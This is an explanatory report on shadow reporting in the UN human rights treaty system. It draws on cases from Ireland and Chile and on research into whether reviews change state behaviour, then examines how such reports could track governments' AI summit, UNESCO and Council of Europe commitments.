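# Shadow reporting on governments' AI summit and UN commitments

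## What is a shadow report, and which AI promises could one cover?

A shadow report is an independent account of how far a government has kept its promises, written to supplement or contradict the government's own account. The practice developed around the United Nations (UN) human rights treaties. States that join one of these treaties must report periodically to a treaty body, a UN committee of independent experts, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) send the same committee their own reports.

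Since 2023 governments have also made many promises about artificial intelligence. They made some at summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with a fifth to follow in Geneva in 2027, and others through resolutions of the UN General Assembly. None of the summit promises is legally binding, and nobody has the job of checking them. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found no framework that tracks progress from one summit to the next, and warned that without formal monitoring the commitments risk becoming performative. Shadow reporting is one possible way to check whether governments keep them.

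### The report and its neighbours

The Right to Education Initiative describes shadow reports as a way for NGOs to supplement or provide an alternative to the reports governments must submit under human rights treaties. Governments tend to emphasize progress and play down violations, so a committee that hears only from them will miss much of what has gone wrong.

Child Rights Connect's *Alternative Report*, a guide for groups that write to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, gives a narrower definition. Under it, an author independent of the government assesses one country against the Convention on the Rights of the Child and two of its protocols, and submits the report to the committee. The guide asks authors to follow the same order of topics as the state, so that committee members can read the two reports together and check both against the committee's last concluding observations,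 the findings and recommendations it publishes after reviewing a state. It also asks them to start from the date of those observations, comment on what the state claimed and left out, explain their method, and record good practice as well as gaps. A comprehensive report may be up to 10,000 words long.

Child Rights Connect calls this document an "alternative report". It also accepts "complementary", "supplementary" or "NGO" report, but advises against "shadow report" because the phrase can have negative connotations and compromise the report's legitimacy. Legitimacy matters because the report has influence only if the committee trusts it. Other groups, including the Right to Education Initiative, use "shadow report" for the same kind of document.

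A promise from the Seoul summit helps show how a shadow report differs from similar things. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics on risk thresholds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A risk threshold is the level of danger beyond which a model needs further safeguards. The ministers aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris, according to the text that the Australian Department of Industry reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

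A shadow report on that promise would compare the sentence the ministers agreed to with what one of their governments had done about it by February 2025, and give the evidence. The government's own report would probably list the meetings it held and the research it paid for. A policy critique would judge the promise against the critic's idea of good policy, and might argue that thresholds are a poor tool or that ministers should have promised licensing instead. A ranking would place all 27 countries on a common scale, such as readiness for AI, and a country could come top without having done any work on thresholds.

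Most outside writing about the summits so far is critique. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, for instance, calls the governance commitments made in New Delhi "minimal and operationally thin". That assesses the quality of the promises, but checking whether a country such as Kenya or Japan has kept them takes different evidence.

### Accountability politics

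In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international advocacy networks, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named the tactic behind shadow reports "accountability politics". It means trying to hold governments to principles and policies they have already endorsed. Once a government has taken a public position, campaigners can compare its conduct with its words and publicise any differences.

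Shadow reports appeal to campaigners because the government has already accepted part of their argument. A campaigner who wants a government to test dangerous AI models would ordinarily have to show that testing is worthwhile. If the government has already said so in a signed declaration, the only remaining dispute is whether it has done the testing, which is mostly a matter of fact.

But a shadow report can only test a government against what it chose to say. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, so people can at least ask later whether a given government did. The New Delhi text, in the copy that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, is much harder to use because its endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a series of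 voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks. A government that takes note of a charter has arguably kept its word as soon as it endorses the text. Governments that dislike scrutiny could also respond by promising less next time.

### Treaties, political commitments and resolutions

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state that consents to a treaty must carry it out in good faith, and the other parties can hold it legally responsible if it does not. The main human rights treaties also require states to report to a committee, which gives NGOs an official report to shadow and a fixed date to aim for.

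A political commitment creates no legal obligation. Governments can agree to one in a day, without ratification by their parliaments, and a government that breaks it suffers at most damage to its reputation. The New Delhi text makes its status explicit by using the word "voluntary" throughout, several times alongside "non-binding". The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no such label, so readers have to infer their legal status from the wording. In them, governments "affirm", "resolve", "intend" and "plan", and they include no clauses on ratification or entry into force. The weaker form can attract a wider range of governments. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and it is hard to picture those six ratifying a common treaty on AI.

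General Assembly resolutions are different, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can make recommendations to member states but cannot legislate for them. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) described the Assembly's first resolution on AI as non-binding. Within the UN, the Assembly has real powers, including control of the budget and the right to create new bodies. It used that right in August 2025 to set up two institutions, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Scientific Panel is an independent group of 40 experts who are to assess the evidence about AI every year, and the Global Dialogue is a forum where governments discuss how to govern AI. No state has to act on anything either of them produces.

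The summit promises partly overlap with binding law. When ministers in Seoul discussed AI that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, they also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and international human rights law. States that have joined those treaties are bound by them whether or not they went to Seoul. On these points, a shadow report could cite a legal obligation as well as a political one, and the human rights treaties already have committees to receive it.

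### The promises so far

The table lists the summit documents and the main UN decisions by date. The summit figures come from official copies of each text.

| Date | Document | Who endorsed it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Political commitment |
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | General Assembly, without a vote | Recommendation |
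| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on AI safety science | 10 countries and the EU | Political commitment |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Political commitment |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity | General Assembly, without a vote | Recommendation |
| 22 September 2024 | Resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact | General Assembly | Recommendation |
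| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Political commitment |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly, without a vote | Creates two UN bodies; binds no state to follow them |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | General Assembly, 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Internal UN decision |
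| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Political commitment |

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers range from 88 to 92, almost entirely because some joined later than others. Governments met on 19 February, and the declaration was published late on Saturday 21 February. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations that day. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89, with Bangladesh added. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 by 24 February, after Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The Ministry of External Affairs lists 92, and Colombia is the only name on its list that the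 earlier counts do not explain. The ministry's figure is the one to use, but two of the 92 are not countries. Research ICT Africa overlooked the same distinction when it wrote of 88 countries.

Sources disagree on the Paris figure. Research ICT Africa counted 61 countries, while the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, 58 of them countries.

A shadow reporter needs these lists because a government is accountable only for what it endorsed, and the signatories changed from one summit to the next. The United Kingdom and the United States endorsed texts at every summit except Paris. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul ones, so a shadow report can't fault it for failing to deliver the thresholds that other countries' ministers promised in Seoul. Only eight countries and the EU appear on all five summit lists. The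 countries are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

It can be hard to tell which states have promised anything through a UN resolution. States do not sign resolutions, and when the General Assembly adopts one without a vote, there is no record of who was in favour. Co-sponsorship is better evidence of a government's own position. The United States led the drafting of the first resolution in the table, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). More than 120 other states backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a notice from UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. A state's failure to object is much weaker evidence. The Assembly set up the Scientific Panel in 2025 without a vote, but six months later the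 United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members and, with Paraguay, voted no. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". An accusation that the United States broke a promise to support either body would therefore be hard to justify.

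UN members have since become more divided on AI governance. On 25 November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a further draft on the subject by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The table excludes this draft because a committee draft becomes a resolution only if the full Assembly adopts it.

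### Governments' promises and companies' promises

One of the more tangible things governments promised was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the public sector's capability to test AI for safety and carry out research, in partnership with other countries. In Seoul, leaders backed efforts to create or expand such institutes, and ministers planned to use them to share test data and write common testing guidelines. Official names vary, and some have changed. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute. Institutes are a convenient subject for a shadow report because anyone can check whether they exist and what they have published.

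Governments have less control over what an institute can test. Where no law compels a developer to open an unreleased model to inspectors, the institute needs the developer's consent, so governments sought promises from companies as well. The two sets of promises are easy to confuse because they were often made at the same meetings. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day at Bletchley, lists ten countries and the EU alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At Seoul, companies made a separate set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leaders' own declaration only "notes".

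A shadow report on governments covers the promises that governments made. If a developer breaks one of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that doesn't mean a signatory of the Seoul Declaration has broken a promise. But the ministers in Seoul recognised their own role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models that are developed in their countries and could pose severe risks. A shadow report could fairly cover whether a ministry has promoted such evaluations, and it may have done so even if a company in its country refused to be evaluated.

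Some sentences fall between the two. At Bletchley, governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They mostly had companies in mind, and committed themselves only to encouraging this openness, which a government could do by giving a speech.

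## How does shadow reporting work in the human rights system, and does it change what states do?

The treaty bodies that receive shadow reports have 10 to 25 members each, according to the *Simple Guide to the UN Treaty Bodies* (2022) from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that trains campaigners to use the system. States elect the members for four-year terms, and the UN pays them an allowance rather than a salary.

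A committee cannot make a government follow its advice. It also has little capacity to gather facts itself, so it relies heavily on outside groups for any account of a country that differs from the government's.

### The review cycle

The reporting cycle begins with a report from the state. The Convention against Torture requires the first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. Some governments consult NGOs while drafting, which gives those groups a chance to correct errors before the report is submitted. South Africa did so for its first report on economic, social and cultural rights, and told the committee that it had worked NGO comments into the final draft. According to ISHR's online course, three NGOs still submitted a report of their own, mostly about the treatment of human rights defenders. The committee's 2018 findings included a paragraph on defenders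 with three recommendations. ISHR considers consultations with governments worthwhile only where groups face little risk of retaliation for speaking up.

Anybody can submit a shadow report, without UN accreditation or a law degree. Some are long. For Australia's 2014 review by the Committee against Torture, the Human Rights Law Centre drew on a coalition of NGOs to write a 115-page report, which 77 organisations endorsed. The report included short recommendations for the committee.

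Before a committee meets a government, it sends the government a "list of issues", which contains written questions that shape the review. Groups can propose questions for the list, and this may be where they have the most influence. Some committees won't raise a topic in the meeting unless it was on the list, and will only make recommendations on topics raised in the meeting, so a group that saves its evidence for the final shadow report can be too late. In 2018, a coalition including Chinese Human Rights Defenders suggested questions about Tibetans and Uighurs to the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which included them in its list for China.

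Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee first sends the state questions, and the answers serve as the state's report. NGOs therefore have to present their arguments before the government has written anything they can dispute.

Next, the committee questions a government delegation in public. NGOs don't take part in the questioning, but they can brief committee members beforehand, and members may then raise their evidence with the officials. Afterwards the committee publishes its concluding observations. It can mark some recommendations as urgent and ask the government to respond quickly. The Committee against Torture asks for a response within one year. NGOs can submit their own account when the government responds, and another at the next review.

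### A case from Ireland

Four orders of Catholic nuns ran Ireland's Magdalene Laundries as businesses, and the last one closed in 1996. In a submission to the Committee against Torture before its first review of Ireland, the survivors' group Justice for Magdalenes (2011) wrote that an estimated tens of thousands of girls and women "were imprisoned, forced to carry out unpaid labour" and severely maltreated in the laundries. *UNCAT 2011*, the campaign's own history of the case by Justice for Magdalenes Research, reports that the group attached anonymous testimony from four women, who said police officers brought back those who escaped.

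Ireland ratified the convention only in 2002, six years after the last laundry closed, which posed a legal difficulty for the group. It argued that the violation had continued because, since 2002, the state had neither investigated the abuse nor ensured that the women got redress, both of which the convention requires.

In Geneva, the top civil servant at Ireland's justice department told the committee that "the vast majority" of the women had entered voluntarily, and that his department knew of no complaints to the police. Felice Gaer, who was chairing, answered that people act voluntarily only if they are informed and free to leave. She added that the committee had heard testimony about locked doors and police capturing and returning people, which matches the women's accounts in the shadow report.

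The committee published its findings in June 2011, about two months after the group submitted its report. Women's Legal Landmarks' *Concluding Observations of UN Committee against Torture regarding the Magdalene Laundries (2011)* (2017) records that the committee asked Ireland to investigate promptly, independently and thoroughly, to prosecute where appropriate, and to provide redress with an enforceable right to compensation. The committee gave the government a year to respond.

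The effect on Irish policy is harder to determine. The government set up an inter-departmental committee to establish the facts of the state's involvement, and it reported in February 2013. The prime minister apologised to the women that month, and a payment scheme followed. But ministers had begun to act before the UN committee ruled. On 20 May 2011, the day the campaigners took their case to Geneva, O'Sullivan (2011) reported that the justice minister already had a draft proposal on the laundries and meant to take it to cabinet by early June. The approaching UN hearing may have prompted that draft, sped it up, or made no difference.

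The campaigners also did not think Ireland had done what the committee asked. A year later, they called the state's response "lacking in compassion", according to PILA's *Victim support group says Irish government gave inadequate response* (2012). In 2017 they returned to the committee with Justice for Magdalenes Research's *NGO submission to the UN Committee against Torture in respect of Ireland*, which covered the same three recommendations.

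### Do committees use what outside groups tell them?

Several researchers have tried to measure the share of NGO recommendations that committees adopt by matching the wording of NGO submissions to concluding observations. But a match doesn't prove influence, as Takata (2024) points out in *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities*. Committee members also read other sources, including papers from the previous review. If a country's prisons are badly overcrowded, a committee may well recommend action whether or not an NGO raises the issue.

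Takata made a narrower count of how often committee members openly relied on outside sources when they questioned states. It covers three recent sessions each of the committees on civil and political rights, racial discrimination, and discrimination against women. It includes only the 26 reviews for which the committee had heard from both NGOs and a national human rights institution, an official body with a legal mandate to protect human rights.

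NGOs sent 201 reports for these reviews, but members attributed information to them only ten times. Members cited the national institutions, which had sent 27 reports, 15 times. They also referred to outside information 251 times without identifying the source, with phrases such as "according to reliable sources".

Discretion is a more likely explanation than neglect for there being only ten citations from 201 reports. A committee member who names an NGO may expose it to reprisals, and also invites the delegation to attack the source instead of answering the question. When a member cited Amnesty International in 1991, India's delegation called the report "one-sided and not impartial". Members name NGOs much more freely when they draft general guidance on a treaty, where no particular government has to defend itself. When the Human Rights Committee revised its guidance on peaceful assembly,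 176 of its members' 400 references to outside submissions were to NGOs, including 42 to Amnesty.

Committees clearly use NGO material, though how often is unknown. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) found that the Committee against Torture typically received more than five alternative accounts for each state report it reviewed between 2007 and 2014. Domestic groups sent more than international ones in all but two of those years. After Ecuador reported in 2009, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that was inconsistent with the government's account, and the committee noted the discrepancy in its concluding observations.

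### Do states then act?

Creamer and Simmons mainly wanted to know whether torture and similar abuses decline as states go through more of these reviews. They collected data on 154 parties to the Convention against Torture from 1988 to 2014. Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed states would mislead, because a richer or more democratic state might both report more and torture less. So they estimated how likely each state was to undergo review in each year, given its wealth, population, political system, past human rights record and several other traits, and weighted each observation based on the inverse of that probability. This gives more weight to states that went through review when their traits made it unlikely, and makes the reviewed and unreviewed groups resemble each other on the traits in the model.

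They measured results with a score for protection from abuses such as torture, killings and disappearances, on which one unit equals one standard deviation. Each additional review was associated with a score about 0.235 higher two years later. Argentina's score rose by a similar amount, 0.267, between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was purging the leadership of the army and police. The estimated effect of a single review, apart from a state's history of earlier ones, was 0.15, which was barely distinguishable from zero and not statistically significant in some versions of the model. Any benefit from the reviews therefore seems to build up over repeated reviews.

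These figures cover the whole process, in which a state reports, NGOs reply, and a committee asks questions and makes recommendations. No one has yet measured the contribution of the shadow reports separately on a comparable scale.

Creamer and Simmons think the reviews work mostly by giving people in a country information they can use against their government. In 15 Latin American countries, they found that coverage in the leading newspapers rose sharply in the year of a review and stayed above its earlier level the year after. They also searched parliamentary debates in Chile, Argentina and Mexico for signs that legislators had noticed the reviews.

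In April 2009, Chilean groups told the UN Committee against Torture in a shadow report that the country's legal definition of torture fell short of the Convention against Torture. The committee put the same point at the top of its recommendations in May. President Michelle Bachelet cited the recommendations when she presented a bill that September, but it never got out of the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another bill in 2014, also to comply with the committee. It became law in 2016, seven years after the shadow report, but only after senators had removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and time limits for torture. The committee had also pressed Chile on its amnesty laws and time limits, and congress has debated both without changing them.

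The Chilean case is easier to interpret than the Irish one because Chilean politicians put their reasons on record, while we can only guess at the Irish minister's. But Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because its press, civil society and legislatures made an effect plausible there, so the Chilean case shows that the mechanism can work but is little evidence of how often it does. Even in neighbouring Argentina, legislators took eight years to act on a 2004 recommendation to create a body for preventing torture.

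The evidence on women's rights is similar. *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties* (Hicks, 2021), a review written for the British government, describes Creamer and Simmons's study of 188 countries. They found that reviews under the women's rights convention had small but continuous positive effects. Hicks also covers several large studies that found no systematic improvement from ratifying human rights treaties. These findings are compatible because a state can ratify a treaty and then never submit to a review.

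The evidence is less encouraging for established democracies. The legal scholar Jasper Krommendijk studied state reporting in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. He concluded, in a passage Hicks quotes, that the committees' defective design and limited legitimacy made their recommendations less effective, but that the recommendations sometimes had an effect, particularly when domestic groups mobilised around them. This fits Simmons's earlier finding that treaties helped most in partial and transitional democracies. People in stable autocracies can't safely organise around a treaty, while people in stable democracies have less need to. This matters for AI because nearly all of the eight countries on every AI summit list are established democracies.

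### Why cause is hard to show

Weighting can only correct for measured traits. A government that reports to the UN in Geneva and tolerates critics who do the same may differ in unmeasured ways from one that does neither. For example, its justice minister may already want reform, in which case it might have reduced abuse in its police stations even without the reporting.

Creamer and Simmons tested how much of this hidden difference their finding could withstand. It stayed significant at the usual 5 per cent level until they assumed that reviewed states had an unexplained advantage of 0.1 on the protection scale, less than half the size of the estimated effect. With an advantage of 0.16, it was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. A moderate bias would therefore put the result in doubt.

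Some evidence suggests the bias is not that large. A state's existing human rights record did not predict whether it would report. The states that never reported began with better average scores than the others, then fell behind those that took part. Regime type shows up more in what states write than in whether they report. Autocracies do report but often whitewash, while new democracies report less often and with unusual candour.

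The effect of shadow reports is also hard to isolate. The Committee against Torture receives more of them on countries with worse records, but local groups become much more reluctant to write them where governments torture systematically. The number of reports on a country therefore depends on how much abuse there is to report and how safe it is to report it, and both factors also affect whether the government improves.

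The UN's recent money troubles could eventually provide a better test. Committees had to postpone dozens of reviews in 2025 for reasons that probably had little to do with the states concerned, so researchers may be able to compare those states with states reviewed on schedule.

### Late reports, backlogs and reprisals

Many states report late or not at all. At the end of 2017, according to Creamer and Simmons, 25 of the 162 parties to the Convention against Torture had never filed a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 had a later report overdue, so 38 per cent of the parties were behind. The committee has begun to review some states that have not filed a first report. NGO evidence presumably carries more weight in those reviews, but the committee has no official account to test it against.

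If every state reported on time, the committees could not keep up. The pandemic left them with 443 state reports awaiting review in December 2021, by ISHR's count. Then the UN ran short of cash. According to ISHR's *UN80*, committee chairs told the General Assembly in late 2025 that they had lost 30 per cent of their meeting time, which postponed 39 state reviews and decisions on 185 individual complaints. The committee on disability rights alone had 54 reports waiting, a delay of nearly five years.

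*At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, ISHR and other NGOs, sets out the causes. Member states pay their dues late, and the UN has no cash reserves. States have also refused to fund the committees at the level an agreed formula requires, and budget decisions have now cut 18 of the committees' support posts, a fall of 16 per cent from 2025. A plan for a predictable calendar, with a review every eight years, remains unfunded. Even if the UN paid for it, the interval would be twice that in the Convention against Torture, which is a long time to wait if the benefits come from repeated reviews.

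Outside groups have lost access as well. Since January 2024 they have not been able to brief committees online during sessions, so they must travel to Geneva, and the UN often confirms meetings too late for them to get a visa. The submission reports that 65 organisations took part in private briefings with the Committee against Torture in 2025, down from 111 in 2023. Participation in the Human Rights Committee's sessions fell from 220 in 2024 to 94 in 2025. The cancellation of one of that committee's three sessions in 2025 explains only part of the fall, since it alone would have reduced the number to about 147.

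Attempts to save time can also remove a stage at which NGOs can contribute. According to the UN's *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, the disability committee tried out a fast track in March 2026 for first reports from the least developed countries and small island states. The committee schedules a meeting with the government as soon as the report arrives. This should shorten the queue, but it appears to skip the list of issues.

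Some groups face much worse consequences for taking part. When the Committee against Torture reviewed Burundi in 2016, a coalition of Burundian and international organisations submitted a joint report. After the first day, the government said it had not had time to study the allegations, and its delegation stayed away from the rest of the review. The authorities also threatened to disbar Burundian lawyers who had participated. The committee finished the review without the delegation, and the UN Human Rights Council condemned the threat in the resolution that set up a commission of inquiry on Burundi. In 2023, Burundi's delegation walked out of a review by the Human Rights Committee because certain activists were in the room.

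The 2026 submission says the fear of reprisals is acute in many countries but doesn't give a number of cases. Any count would miss the groups that were too frightened to report. The committees still lack a common way of handling reprisals, and NGOs asked them to adopt one in June 2026, in Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies*.

### What the model depends on

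Shadow reporting in the human rights system relies on five features: a fixed text, a duty on states to report, an expert audience, repeated review and published findings.

The text of a commitment has to be precise enough to settle an argument. When Irish officials told the Committee against Torture that no woman had made a criminal complaint, Gaer defeated that defence by replying that the convention "doesn't say 'seeks' redress, it says 'obtains'". Campaigners would find it hard to rebut a government this way using a declaration whose signatories merely "take note of" something.

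A duty to report is useful to outside groups, but governments may report without one. In 1956 the UN asked its members to report every three years on how they were carrying out the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty. Half of them did so in the first round and more than 80 per cent in the second. But the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was made up of governments, reviewed the reports only perfunctorily, and the exercise achieved little. This suggests that voluntary reporting does little good unless someone reads the reports properly.

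A shadow report gains most of its authority when a treaty committee adopts one of its points. Governments can dismiss an NGO as hostile or foreign, and often do. It is more awkward for them to dismiss experts they helped elect under a treaty they chose to join, particularly when those experts have read both the government's report and the NGO's.

Repeated reviews let a committee return to promises that a government hoped had been forgotten. The committee's recommendations also tend to become more detailed with each round, which makes it harder for governments to answer vaguely. The statistical evidence for the reviews also depends on repetition, since Creamer and Simmons found a clear effect only from a state's accumulated history of reviews.

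Finally, the findings have to be public, because a committee can't enforce them and has to leave that to people in the country concerned. In 2014, Chile's deputies could cite recommendations the committee had made five years earlier because anyone could look them up.

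## What official reviews of governments' AI commitments exist?

No official body checks the summit promises, but some other AI commitments have official reviews or soon will. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, asks its member states to report on the AI ethics principles they adopted in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has an AI treaty that will require reports once it takes effect. The UN General Assembly plans to review the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that begins in September 2027.

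### Why the summits have no review

The host country of each AI summit sets the agenda and puts together a temporary team to run it. Afterward, no permanent office remains to check what governments did about the declaration. In an April 2026 analysis available on the website of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and NGOs, Hickok and colleagues wrote that the summit series has no central secretariat, coordinating body or transparent way of choosing hosts. They added that the New Delhi Declaration sets up no mechanism for tracking its voluntary commitments.

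The summits also lack a standard procedure for receiving outside contributions, so a group that wrote a shadow report on a summit promise would have no official body to send it to. India made more room for NGOs than some earlier hosts and put their sessions on the main programme. But civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there.

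*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is more optimistic and describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. The summits do recur, which at least lets governments set deadlines. In Seoul, for instance, they got companies to promise risk management frameworks in time for the Paris summit. But a deadline leads to a review only if someone at the next summit asks what happened, and each host can leave that question off the agenda.

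Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) suggested a partial remedy in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They wanted ministers and technical experts to meet between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments. A small permanent team would carry knowledge from one host to the next, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together. They also considered a fully independent secretariat in an international organisation, but preferred the smaller team because it would avoid creating a large bureaucracy. The paper's 30 authors included staff of Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and organisers of earlier summits joined a workshop on the proposals.

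Eighteen months later, governments had done little of this. In their July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They again called for a durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, technical meetings and a separate track for advanced AI, which implies that governments had not properly adopted any of the four.

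Practice has come closest to the advice on hosting. The 2025 memo recommended choosing hosts two years ahead, and by July 2026 countries had announced plans to host through 2028. It also recommended that countries bid to host and then vote, but there is no sign that this has happened. When Hickok and colleagues wrote in April, the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would host in 2028, but nobody had confirmed it. The summits have also stayed roughly annual, as the memo advised, but they already were when it came out.

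Even if governments had accepted every recommendation, the result would not have resembled a treaty body. Velasco and colleagues proposed a core group of countries with advanced AI industries, expertise or regulation, joined by the leading AI companies. Governments in that group would have checked one another's promises with the companies present. Hickok and colleagues instead want NGOs and academics to attend the same meetings as governments and help set the agenda. A small group might speak more frankly about dangerous models, but it could also more easily hide an embarrassing finding. Meanwhile, outsiders have started tracking commitments themselves, or have at least promised to. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) includes a pledge to track past and future summit commitments.

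### UNESCO's request for reports

All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the agency's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, more than twice as many countries as any summit declaration covers. Audrey Azoulay, then the director-general, said UNESCO would help them carry it out and "ask them to report regularly on their progress and practices", in a statement reprinted in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议* (2021). States therefore assess themselves at UNESCO's request. OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes implementation as voluntary.

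UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which members adopted in the same month as the one on AI, gives some idea of how many states answer such requests. The first consolidated report on it came out in September 2025 and drew on accounts from 77 countries, according to *ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開* (2025), a notice from Japan's National Diet Library. After almost four years, only about two in five members had reported. If states treat the AI recommendation similarly, NGOs in most countries will have no official report to shadow. A consolidated report is also a weak substitute for a country review, since it mainly describes trends across the countries that replied.

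UNESCO has put much of its effort into helping governments rather than judging them. By its own count, it helped 60 member states bring the principles into their laws and policies in 2024. It presents its Readiness Assessment Methodology as a way for member states to work out what they need to do to implement the Recommendation. At least some of the resulting studies are public, including the UN Development Programme's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which can be downloaded from the agency's website.

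A country that is ready to carry out a promise may not do so. It could, for example, have good laws and skilled regulators but still let its police use AI in ways the Recommendation warns against. The assessments are therefore more useful to a shadow reporter as a baseline than as evidence of compliance. If an assessment finds a gap in a country's rules, an NGO can check three years later whether the government has closed it, using a description of the problem that the government helped to produce.

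At a session in Geneva in July 2026, officials from UNESCO and the Swiss foreign ministry, an organiser of the next summit in 2027, discussed lessons from UNESCO's Recommendation and preparations for the summit, according to the Global Network Initiative.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains the nearest official equivalent to the human rights reporting cycle. Within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", each party must report what it has done to apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and to address the risks from private actors' AI (Council of Europe, 2024). The parties' duties are fairly broad and include protecting privacy, giving people an effective way to complain, and managing risks, including by testing systems before their first use where appropriate.

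The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined. The Conference can recommend ways to interpret and apply the convention. Its recommendations will not be binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe will provide the Conference with a permanent secretariat, which the AI summits lack.

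Much of the procedure does not exist yet. The treaty leaves the format and process of the reports to the Conference, which has twelve months from the treaty's entry into force to agree its rules by consensus. The treaty sets no interval between later reports and no timetable for meetings, and its reporting article does not require the reports to be published. NGOs have a recognised role, since the Conference is supposed to facilitate cooperation with them and may hold public hearings, but this falls well short of a right to submit a shadow report and have it read. Groups that want such a right should probably press for it while governments are writing the rules.

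Review by government representatives worked poorly for the UN's voluntary reports on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The convention could avoid this problem, because the Conference can propose ways to bring in outside expertise.

The convention also requires each party to have independent bodies that oversee compliance, a role that data protection authorities or national human rights institutions could take on. As in the UN committees, a critical report from one of these bodies might carry more weight than one from an NGO.

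For reviewing the summit promises, the treaty's exclusions are a bigger problem than its procedure. National defence is outside its scope. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The summits dealt largely with testing frontier models, often before release, and with risks such as chemical and biological weapons, so a government could probably abandon its Seoul promise on risk thresholds and still report that it had complied with the convention.

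The treaty's requirements for companies can also vary, because each party can choose whether to apply the principles and obligations to them directly or to take "other appropriate measures". A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, regretted that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. It wanted member states, when ratifying the treaty, to apply it in full to private actors.

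No government has to report yet. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It had 21 signatures in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), and the only ratification mentioned there is the European Union's, in May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

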